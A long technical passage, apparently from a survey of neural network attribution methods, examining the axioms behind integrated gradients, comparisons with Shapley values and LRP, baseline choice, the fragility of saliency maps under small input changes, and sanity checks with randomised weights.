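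Gradient × input fails sensitivity(a) on the saturation example. Sundararajan and colleagues show that guided backpropagation and deconvolution also fail it, using the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 2 to 0. But both methods give x₂ zero attribution for every input, because the signal returning to ReLU(x₂) is negative and they block negative signals at a ReLU.

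Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, make a small correction to the original proof of completeness. The proof assumes only that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, which is not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions of limited steepness that have a slope at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the condition on steepness, but a path can still run along a bend, where the function has no slope.

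The minimum of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), illustrates the problem at the input (1, 1). The path from (0, 0) runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where the function's gradient is undefined, so integrated gradients is undefined too. Software still returns numbers, but they depend on how the network computes the minimum. If it uses x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the usual convention for ReLU's slope at zero gives all the credit to x₁. If it uses x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), all the credit goes to x₂. At such a tie, the computed attributions violate both symmetry and implementation invariance. Ties can occur in flat regions of an image, where a max-pooling unit compares equal values.

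### Other paths between the same two points

Nothing so far requires a straight line. One could brighten the left half of the photograph first and the right half afterwards. A path method follows some chosen path γ from the baseline to the input and credits each input with the changes that its own movement causes:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

Lerma and Lucas give an example where the attributions are areas. The function is F = x₁·x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each variable one half. A path that runs along the bottom and then up the right side gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The attributions add up to 1 on every path, so completeness is no basis for choosing between paths.

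Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy all of implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They took this from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing costs. In a cost-sharing problem, several people each demand some quantity of a service, F is the total cost of meeting their demands, and the task is to divide that cost among them. Integrated gradients corresponds to a solution to this problem that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

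Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not carry over to networks. Friedman considered only functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative, because more demand never makes a bill smaller. A network's score can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. This also allows some strange methods. For the product x₁·x₂, one such method uses a path that first goes all the way round the square, along the bottom, up the right side, back along the top and down the left side. It then goes along the bottom and up the right side again to end at (1, 1). On the way back along the top, x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1, which adds −1 to x₁'s attribution. The two trips along the bottom add nothing, because x₂ is zero there. The result is −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, although raising x₁ never lowers this function anywhere on the square.

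The roundabout method satisfies all four axioms, but its numbers can't come from any average of monotone paths, on which each input only moves towards its final value. One could still call it a path method of a kind, but then Friedman's theorem would not support the claim, because the theorem covers only monotone paths.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions when the score never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their final values. This requirement is mild and hard to object to. The methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages.

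The other uniqueness claim was that integrating along a straight line is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the definition of symmetry, which constrains the path only when two features have equal values in both the baseline and the input. For any other pair, the path may bend. Their counterexample adds a bend to each coordinate that vanishes exactly when the two coordinates are equal at both ends of the path. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

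*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method designed for practical use, also keeps symmetry without a straight path. It uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change next, in order to reduce noise in the map, and its appendix proves that interchangeable pixels with equal values still change together. Its path depends on the network as well as the two end points, so it is not a path method as defined above, but it still shows that symmetry alone is a weak argument for the straight line.

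### What singles out the straight line

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) collects several sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Each set adds a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues did not impose, so the argument for the method depends on whether that requirement is justified.

Affine scale invariance is the easiest addition to accept. If someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the attributions should stay the same. Then the paths between all pairs of points must be stretched and shifted copies of one path, the path from all zeros to all ones. Every input starts at 0 and ends at 1 on that path, so symmetry applies to every pair of inputs. They must therefore stay equal along the path, which makes it straight. This argument only compares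 methods that use a single monotone path, so it does not rule out averages over several paths, such as Shapley values.

To rule out the averages as well, one can require proportionality. If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, then each attribution must be proportional to its input. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. For example, F = (x₁ + x₂)³ has a score of 64 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives 16 to x₁ and 48 to x₂, in the ratio 1 to 3, while Shapley values give 19 and 45. If the inputs are dollars that two people put into a common fund, proportional shares are plainly fairer. It is less obvious why this should apply to neighbouring pixels, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing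 costs than for explaining models.

Integrated gradients can also be singled out using symmetric monotonicity, an axiom that compares inputs across functions. If the slope of F with respect to one input is nowhere greater than the slope of G with respect to another, then the first input's attribution per unit of distance from its baseline must not be greater either. An input that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity. For networks with ReLUs, the result requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or restating symmetric monotonicity so that it does not need slopes at the bends.

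The last characterisation specifies the attributions for products of powers, then extends them to other functions. In x₁²·x₂, with a baseline of zero, x₁ gets two thirds of the score because it accounts for two of the three factors. Sums of such products can approximate any smooth function, and if the attributions converge along with the approximation, they must match integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that the attributions for a ReLU network are the limit of those for smoothed versions of it, except when a stretch of the path lies where the network is not differentiable.

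They think attribution is probably like cost sharing, where no single method can have every desirable property, so they do not conclude that integrated gradients is the best method. Their axioms are more useful for describing when the method suits a problem.

### The disagreement with Shapley values

Shapley values satisfy every axiom in the table, so the original list cannot settle the choice between the two methods. The example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) shows why their answers differ. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ = t and x₂ = 3t, so x₁ is always the smaller. The slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit.

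To calculate the Shapley values, we switch the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time. If x₁ goes first, the minimum stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Switching x₂ then raises the minimum to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order x₁ gets it, and averaging the two orders gives the equal split. The results differ because integrated gradients gives credit to the input that was holding the score down while both grew together, whereas Shapley values split the credit because the score needs both inputs to be present.

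For this function the equal split is arguably more natural, because losing either input would take the score to zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer an example meant to favour integrated gradients. In x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the score to x₁, while Shapley values again give half to each input. The two researchers call the equal split naive given the function's structure. Yet here too, setting either input to zero takes the score to zero. The example is persuasive if attributions should reflect how steeply the score grows with each input, but much less so if they should show what would happen without that input.

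A firmer reason for caution about integrated gradients is that its attributions can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for some common functions, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionate change in the attributions. For example, when the function is the minimum of x₁ and x₂, all the credit goes to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the score is 1 at both points. The Shapley values are one half for each input at both points.

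Integrated gradients takes far less computation than calculating Shapley values exactly, which requires the model's score for every subset of the inputs. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, and the calculation is impossible for the pixels of a photograph, so in practice people approximate Shapley values. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradients, whatever the size of the input.

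### One function and two networks

Implementation invariance is the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues used against LRP. Their example is a pair of networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where the −1 enters, which is the output unit in f and a hidden unit in g. They compute the same function because the expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then neither is positive, so both networks return 0. At the input (3, 1), both return 1.

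With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the path (3t, t). The output unit switches on halfway along, when 3t − 1 − t exceeds 0. Both slopes are 0 for the first half of the path, then 1 and −1 for the second. The attributions are therefore 3 · ½ = 1.5 and 1 · (−½) = −0.5 for both networks.

The published attributions for LRP are (1.5, −0.5) on f and (2, −1) on g. LRP gives these numbers only if the bias is left out of the denominator. In f, the output unit receives 3 and −1, which sum to 2 without the bias, so its relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it receives 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the relevance splits into 2 and −1. The hidden unit then passes its relevance of 2 to x₁, its only input.

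The difference disappears if one keeps the bias in the denominator, as in LRP-0. In f, the contributions 3 and −1 and the bias −1 sum to 1, so x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets −1. In g, the output unit again passes 2 and −1 down. But the hidden unit's total is now 2, and x₁ contributed 3 to it, so x₁ gets 3/2 × 2 = 3. Both networks get (3, −1) because LRP-0 equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, and any two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients.

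| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, as published | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP-0, bias kept in | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Z-plus | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The objection is correct for the version of LRP behind the published numbers, but the example does not support it for LRP as a whole. LRP-0 avoids the objection but breaks conservation, because the bias absorbs −1 and the inputs receive 2 when the score is 1. Leaving the bias out restores conservation but makes the result depend on where the bias is. The defence also does not extend beyond ReLU networks, since LRP-0 and gradient × input differ for functions such as tanh.

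The z-plus rule gives the same answer for f and g only by chance. A network that returns x₁ can be given two extra hidden units that both equal 99·x₂. One feeds the output with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, so they cancel and x₂ has no effect on the score. At the input (1, 1), the positive contributions to the output are 1 and 99, so z-plus gives 99% of the relevance to x₂. LRP-0 gives x₂ zero relevance, because the 99 and −99 it passes back cancel.

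Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, did the same thing to VGG19, a 19-layer image network. They gave it four photographs in a two-by-two grid and cut the connections so that each class score could depend on only one of them. Then they inserted a layer before the classifier. Most of its units passed on the features from the connected photograph. Two more units added up the activity from the other three photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and their contributions cancelled in the next layer. The outputs did not change, but z-plus now assigned almost all of the relevance to photographs that could not affect the score. Integrated gradients assigns such photographs zero because the slope of the score with respect to their pixels is zero.

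Rao and colleagues built this network by hand, and training is unlikely to produce such a perfectly matched pair of units. The construction matters most when someone has a reason to mislead, such as a company that wants an auditor to see relevance in harmless places. A milder form of the problem arises in ordinary use, because many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activity between other layers. Before applying LRP, one can merge such a layer into its neighbour or convert it into a separate layer. Both options give the same predictions, but Rao and colleagues note that they may give different relevance.

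A defender of LRP could answer that two networks may reach the same output by different steps, so explanations of those steps should differ too. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is compatible with this answer because it refers to the process behind a prediction. The answer works better for f and g than for the altered VGG19. That network does process the other three photographs, but LRP is supposed to divide the score, and those photographs contribute nothing to it.

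### What the maps revealed

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two image networks, two text networks and one chemistry network. One of the image networks graded diabetic eye disease, and other researchers later tested the maps with eye doctors on that task. Two of the applications revealed faults.

One text network read questions about tables and predicted the type of answer each one needed, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Programmers used to write rules for this by hand, and the researchers hoped to extract new rules from the attributions. Many of the highlighted words matched familiar rules, such as "how many" for a number. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, probably because of an accident in the training data, like the names that Arras and colleagues found in their linear classifier of newsgroup posts. The attributions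 alone are weaker evidence than the test that pasted the tag onto the Ferrari. An equivalent test here would add "charles" to questions about dates or numbers.

The chemistry network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a target such as a protein. Its input described each atom and each pair of atoms. When the researchers computed the attributions, several atoms in the same molecule had identical values even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. This made the researchers suspect a flaw, and they confirmed it by examining the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically, wherever they were in the molecule.

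## When the map changes and the prediction does not, 2017 to 2021

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline, because the formula does not specify one. Changing the baseline can change the map even when the network, photograph and prediction stay the same. Maps from both integrated gradients and LRP can also change when someone re-encodes the pixels or alters them by amounts too small to see. From 2017 onwards, researchers studied when this happens, whether the method or the network is responsible, and what trade-offs come with preventing it.

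### What a black baseline leaves out

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average slope by x_i − x_i′, its distance from the baseline. When the pixel and the baseline are both black, this distance is zero, so the attribution is zero however steep the slope. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a killer whale photograph that their network classifies correctly, although the map does not highlight the whale's black parts. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, a fatal blood sugar of zero would get no attribution.

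A function of two pixels shows how much depends on the choice. Let 0 mean black and 1 mean white, and let F = x₂(1 − x₁), which is high when x₁ is dark and x₂ is bright. The input (0, 1) has a score of 1, and integrated gradients explains it in three ways:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ (dark) | Attribution of x₂ (bright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
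| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Every row satisfies completeness, so completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly to make it score zero for "elephant", and a map that used it as the baseline would partly reflect the altered photograph. Here, black and white baselines both meet the two conditions but give opposite answers.

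The zero on a black pixel is calculated correctly. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a baseline stands for missing information, which nobody wants a map to highlight. The map correctly accounts for the difference between the photograph's score and that of a black image, but a reader can't tell from it whether the network uses the whale's black skin.

### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

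Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives on Inception V4, an image network with 1,000 classes. One moves every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther away. Every pixel then differs from the original, but the result resembles a photographic negative and still contains much of the original information. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it favours edges and fine detail because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise avoids this bias, but some pixels will match the noise by chance and receive almost no attribution.

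Averaging over many baselines removes these accidental gaps. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, uses other training images as the baselines:

EG_i(x) = average over x′ and t of (x_i − x_i′) · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′))

Here x′ is a random training image and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the training images, although getting close to that total takes more samples than with integrated gradients. No colour automatically gets zero attribution any longer, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

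Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines using deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified images, but did not name a best one. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels, baselines from training images and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so a baseline may do well simply because it matches the test's way of deleting. When they instead deleted a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than chance, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

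A map's appearance also doesn't show whether it reflects what the network uses. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. A simple edge detector outlined the digit neatly, which looked more convincing than the expected gradients map, which highlighted the corner. Removing that patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

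### Other paths, and paths between words

Some researchers changed the path rather than the baseline. *Guided Integrated Gradients* changes the least important pixels first, and its flower pot example shows less noise outside the pot. Another method starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, to avoid artefacts from unnatural images along the way. Cleaner maps are easier to read, but they are not necessarily more faithful. A new path also does not help with black pixels if the baseline is black and each pixel may only move towards its final value, because those pixels never change and so get zero attribution.

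The straight line has a further problem with text. The usual baseline replaces every word vector with zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They concede that no real text corresponds to this input, whereas a black image is at least a possible photograph. The points between zero and a word are unlikely to be words either, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that they "may lie far away from any real word in the vocabulary". The method then relies on the network's slopes at inputs unlike any in its training data.

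Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path that goes from word to word instead. At each step, the method multiplies the slope for each coordinate by the change in that coordinate, then adds up the results. No coordinate may move away from its final value, the same condition that rules out the roundabout path for x₁·x₂. Real words rarely meet this condition, so the method finds the nearest word to each of several evenly spaced points on the straight line, then adjusts any coordinates that break the rule. The adjusted points are close to words but need not be words.

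*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects instead that both kinds of path change the whole sentence at once. It moves one word at a time along a straight line from a baseline to its true value, keeping the other words at their true values. Where possible, the baseline is the MASK token, because some language models learn during training to treat it as a gap in a sentence. The numbers for each word therefore add up to the score lost by masking that word alone, so the total across all words doesn't generally equal the whole score.

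### Adding a constant to every input

A program can store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1, or it can store them as −1 and 0. The picture is the same, and it is easy to adapt a network to the new numbers. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this fact as a test of attribution methods. If m is the constant added to every input, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b needs only a new bias:

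w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The first layer cancels the shift, so everything after it stays the same, including the prediction and the slopes. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

For example, suppose a unit has a weight of 5 and a bias of −1, and a pixel has the value 0.8. The output is 3. After a shift of −1, the pixel is −0.2 and the new bias is 4, so the output is still 3. But gradient × input gives 4 in the first case and −1 in the second, so a pixel that supported the prediction now appears to oppose it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same two numbers, because 0 means black before the shift and white afterwards. If the baseline is black in both cases, the pixel differs from it by 0.8 and the attribution remains 4.

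Kindermans and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. After testing the uniform shift, they added a fixed pattern, such as a checkered box, to every image.

| Method | Shift of −1 | Shift by a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | same map | same map |
| Gradient × input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changes | changes |
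| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same map | changes |
| LRP (zero as the reference) | changes | changes |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, takes its reference from how inputs vary in the data, so the reference shifts with the data. SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over several noisy copies of an image, so its map changes whenever that method's map does. In one experiment, the researchers calculated a pattern that made a drawing of a cat appear in the map of a digit. Every reference-based method they tested except PatternAttribution showed the cat.

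These failures come from a mismatch between the input and its reference. The black baseline fails on the pattern because it stays uniformly dark while every image gains a checkered box. If the user adds the same box to the baseline, the differences x_i − x_i′ and the slopes stay the same, and integrated gradients returns the original map. LRP can avoid the problem in a similar way. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) uses a first-layer rule that measures each pixel from the lowest and highest values allowed. If these limits shift with the encoding, the pixel's contribution in the example above is 4 under both encodings.

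The test is therefore weak evidence against either method in general, but it shows that "zero baseline" is an incomplete description. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network, so zero means that average colour rather than black. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data would undo the shifts they tried, but not every possible transformation. They add that anyone would notice a cat in a digit's map, while a similar fault in audio or text could easily be missed.

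### Small changes to the image

The constant shift alters the network as well as the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed only the image. They looked for changes invisible to a person that changed the map but kept the predicted label. Their main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three methods: gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

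Even when the researchers changed the image at random, moving every pixel up or down by 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the map stayed largely intact, so the maps look more stable than this figure suggests.

Changes designed to move the map had a much larger effect. At each of 300 steps, the researchers calculated and applied the small adjustments that would shift the map's centre furthest. In a correctly classified picture of a truck, a similar procedure moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps also changed dramatically.

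Dombrowski and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which was to make the map match any target they chose. Given a photograph of a dog and the map h_t of a cat, they adjusted the dog photograph to minimise

‖h(x_adv) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

Here x_adv is the altered photograph, h is its map and g is the network's output. The first term makes the map more like the cat's, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and the constant γ sets the balance between them. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, with 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and LRP with the z-plus rule. Every image kept its predicted class, the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth, and the maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map of an ordinary photograph spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

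The six methods also included gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, all of which pass the constant-shift test. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence of stability under small changes. Anyone able to alter an input could exploit this instability, but random noise can also change the maps. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added random noise to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Noise of between 0.5% and 2.5% of the brightness range lowered accuracy only slightly, but the maps became much less similar to the originals.

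Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not to a fault in the methods. A gradient map shows the network's slopes at one input, and if the slopes at a nearby input are different, both maps are correct. This argument is convincing for gradients, which are meant only to measure sensitivity. It is less convincing for integrated gradients and LRP, because a person who reads their maps as each pixel's share of the score will expect two almost identical images with the same score to have similar shares.

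### How the slopes can turn while the score stays the same

The function min(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. Its integrated gradients flip between (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The inputs with a score of 1 form an L with its corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to each arm of the L, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner while the score stays the same. In a real network, the inputs with a given score form a surface in thousands of dimensions, and every ReLU can add a crease to it.

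Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound in their 2019 paper. Let p and p₀ be two inputs with the same score, and let h be the gradient scaled to length 1. For a network with smooth activation functions,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀)

λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby, and d is the distance from p to p₀ along it. The map can change a lot if the surface bends sharply. It can also change a lot if the surface is so folded that two images are close together in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The bound covers only gradients, and an upper limit does not prove that a large change will occur.

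Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of inputs matters. A small change δ alters the slopes by about H·δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of how fast each slope changes as each input changes. In a model that applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε times the total absolute weight. If the weights are equal and the weight vector has a fixed length, this total grows as the square root of the number of inputs, so many tiny changes can add up. Their CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to disturb than the larger ImageNet ones. In this simple model, however, all the slopes change by the same factor, so the pattern of the map stays the same, and only a network with more layers allows it to change.

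### Smoothing the explanation

If creases cause the problem, rounding them off should help. The softplus function is a rounded version of ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU when β is large and bends gently when β is small. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest leaving the trained network unchanged but replacing ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, when calculating the map. In the example of the minimum, written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), this changes the slopes at (1, 1.01) from (1, 0) to about (0.503, 0.497). At (1.01, 1) the slopes are about (0.497, 0.503), so the map hardly changes between the two points.

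In the experiments, lowering β brought back the original maps of the altered images for all six methods. The smoothed maps were considerably harder to change, even when the researchers designed new image alterations specifically against them. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it typically needs a forward and backward pass for each of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, while a smoothed gradient map needs only one pass in each direction.

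The main drawback of smoothing is that it makes the map less faithful. At (1, 1.01), the minimum is 1, but its smoothed version with β = 1 is only 0.31. The slopes describe the smoothed function, which did not produce the prediction. A user can reduce the discrepancy by raising β, but this brings back some of the instability. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that with small β, gradient maps look more like those from LRP and guided backpropagation. Agreement between smoothed maps from different methods may therefore come partly from the smoothing.

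### Training networks to have stable maps

The alternative is to train the network so that its own maps are stable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add a penalty based on integrated gradients to the usual training loss ℓ:

ℓ(x) + λ · max over nearby x′ of Σ_i |IG_i(x, x′)|

Here the path runs from a training image x to a slightly altered copy x′, and the attributions explain the change in the loss rather than in a class score. Each training step searches for the nearby copy that makes the penalty largest, then adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty must use the absolute values of the attributions because, by completeness, their plain sum would equal the change in the loss, and large attributions of opposite sign could cancel without adding to the penalty. With the plain sum and λ = 1, the formula becomes the method of Madry and colleagues, which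 trains networks to keep their predictions stable.

Chen and colleagues tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' procedure. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the share of the highest-ranked pixels (1,000 for flowers, 100 for the other datasets) that stayed at the top after the attack. The last column shows a variant that penalises both the loss and the attributions at the altered image.

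| Images | Ordinary training | Stable predictions | Stable attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% / 46.6% | 98.4% / 62.6% | 98.3% / 72.5% |
| Clothing | 90.9% / 39.0% | 85.7% / 46.1% | 85.4% / 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% / 54.2% | 97.6% / 68.9% | 95.7% / 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% / 8.1% | 83.8% / 55.9% | 82.4% / 66.3% |

Most of the improvement for flowers came from training for stable predictions, which doesn't involve attributions. For clothing, the attribution penalty made the larger difference. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very small, which is fair for the digits but not for clothing, where the error rate rose from 9.1% to 14.6%. On flowers, the version in the formula above kept more of the accuracy, 85.3%, with an overlap of 64.7%. The penalty was still large when training stopped, and training became unstable in deeper networks because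 the calculation needs second derivatives.

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the curvature more directly: weight decay, which keeps the weights small; softplus in place of ReLU during training; and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. Calculating the Hessian exactly takes a backward pass for every input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) calls very time-consuming. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimated its size from random combinations of the slopes, each of which needs only two backward passes. On CIFAR-10, these techniques kept the maps of noisy images closer to the original maps, and combining them worked best. The networks reached accuracies of up to 88%. This test used random noise, which is easier to withstand than changes designed to move the map.

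A stable map can still be unfaithful, since a method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable. Training for stability also produces a different network, with different weights and often lower accuracy. Such training is useful to someone who is still building a system and can accept some loss of accuracy, but the new network's maps can't explain predictions that an older network has already made.

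## Whether the map depends on what the network has learned, 2018 to 2025

A stable map is useful only if it also depends on what the network has learned. A map that stays the same after someone erases that learning cannot explain it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A method that fails them is unsuitable for finding faults in a network, but passing does not guarantee that a method is right.

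### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights of a trained network's top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. They recomputed the map, then randomised the next layer down as well, and repeated this until no trained weights remained. On Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Randomising one layer at a time, while the others kept their trained weights, gave similar results.

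The second test changes the training labels instead. The researchers trained small networks on images of digits or clothing, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled at random. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, and the networks trained on them reproduced more than 95% of those labels but could only guess on new images. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't reflect any relationship between images and labels.

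Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the rank correlation between pixels, both with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
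| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | map stays the same | map changes, but most of the digit stays positive |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | outline stays, signs become unrelated | outline stays, signs change |

Grad-CAM weights the activity in the last convolutional layer by the slopes of the class score. Multiplying its map by the output of guided backpropagation gives sharper detail, but the combined map also failed the first test.

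Guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a network nor training data. The maps looked convincing because people expect an explanation to pick out the object, and edges do that. However, Sixt and colleagues confirmed that part of the published result came from a bug in the code, which kept these maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own runs, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

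### Why the outline survives in integrated gradients

With a black baseline, an integrated gradients map is the image multiplied, pixel by pixel, by a set of slopes. Suppose that strokes of equal brightness cover a fifth of a digit image and the rest is black. Multiplying this image by two unrelated sets of random slopes gives two products that are zero on the background and non-zero on the strokes, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98. With the signs included, the correlation is zero on average.

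The results for real networks also depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the correlation between the original and new integrated gradients maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still resembled each other when the signs were removed, and a reader could make out the bird in a photograph after several rounds of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied ImageNet photographs by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the photograph dominated the product.

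Multiplication by the input explains the maps of digits almost completely but the maps of photographs only partly, because few pixels in a photograph equal the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues show that the architecture also contributes edges, using a network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope for a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions covering it have an active ReLU. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active positions, so the slopes are equal. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the slope. The slopes of an untrained network can therefore show outlines without being multiplied by the input.

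Integrated gradients can pass or fail the test depending on whether the attributions keep their signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that the method passed when Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with signed attributions. This result rebuts the criticism that the map does not depend on the network's weights. It doesn't help a reader who looks at the shape of the highlighted area, because a recognisable bird would appear there even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

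### How z-plus maps lose the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP. Sixt and colleagues tested it in 2020 and found that several of its rules fail in much the same way as guided backpropagation. They also proved why this happens for the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only.

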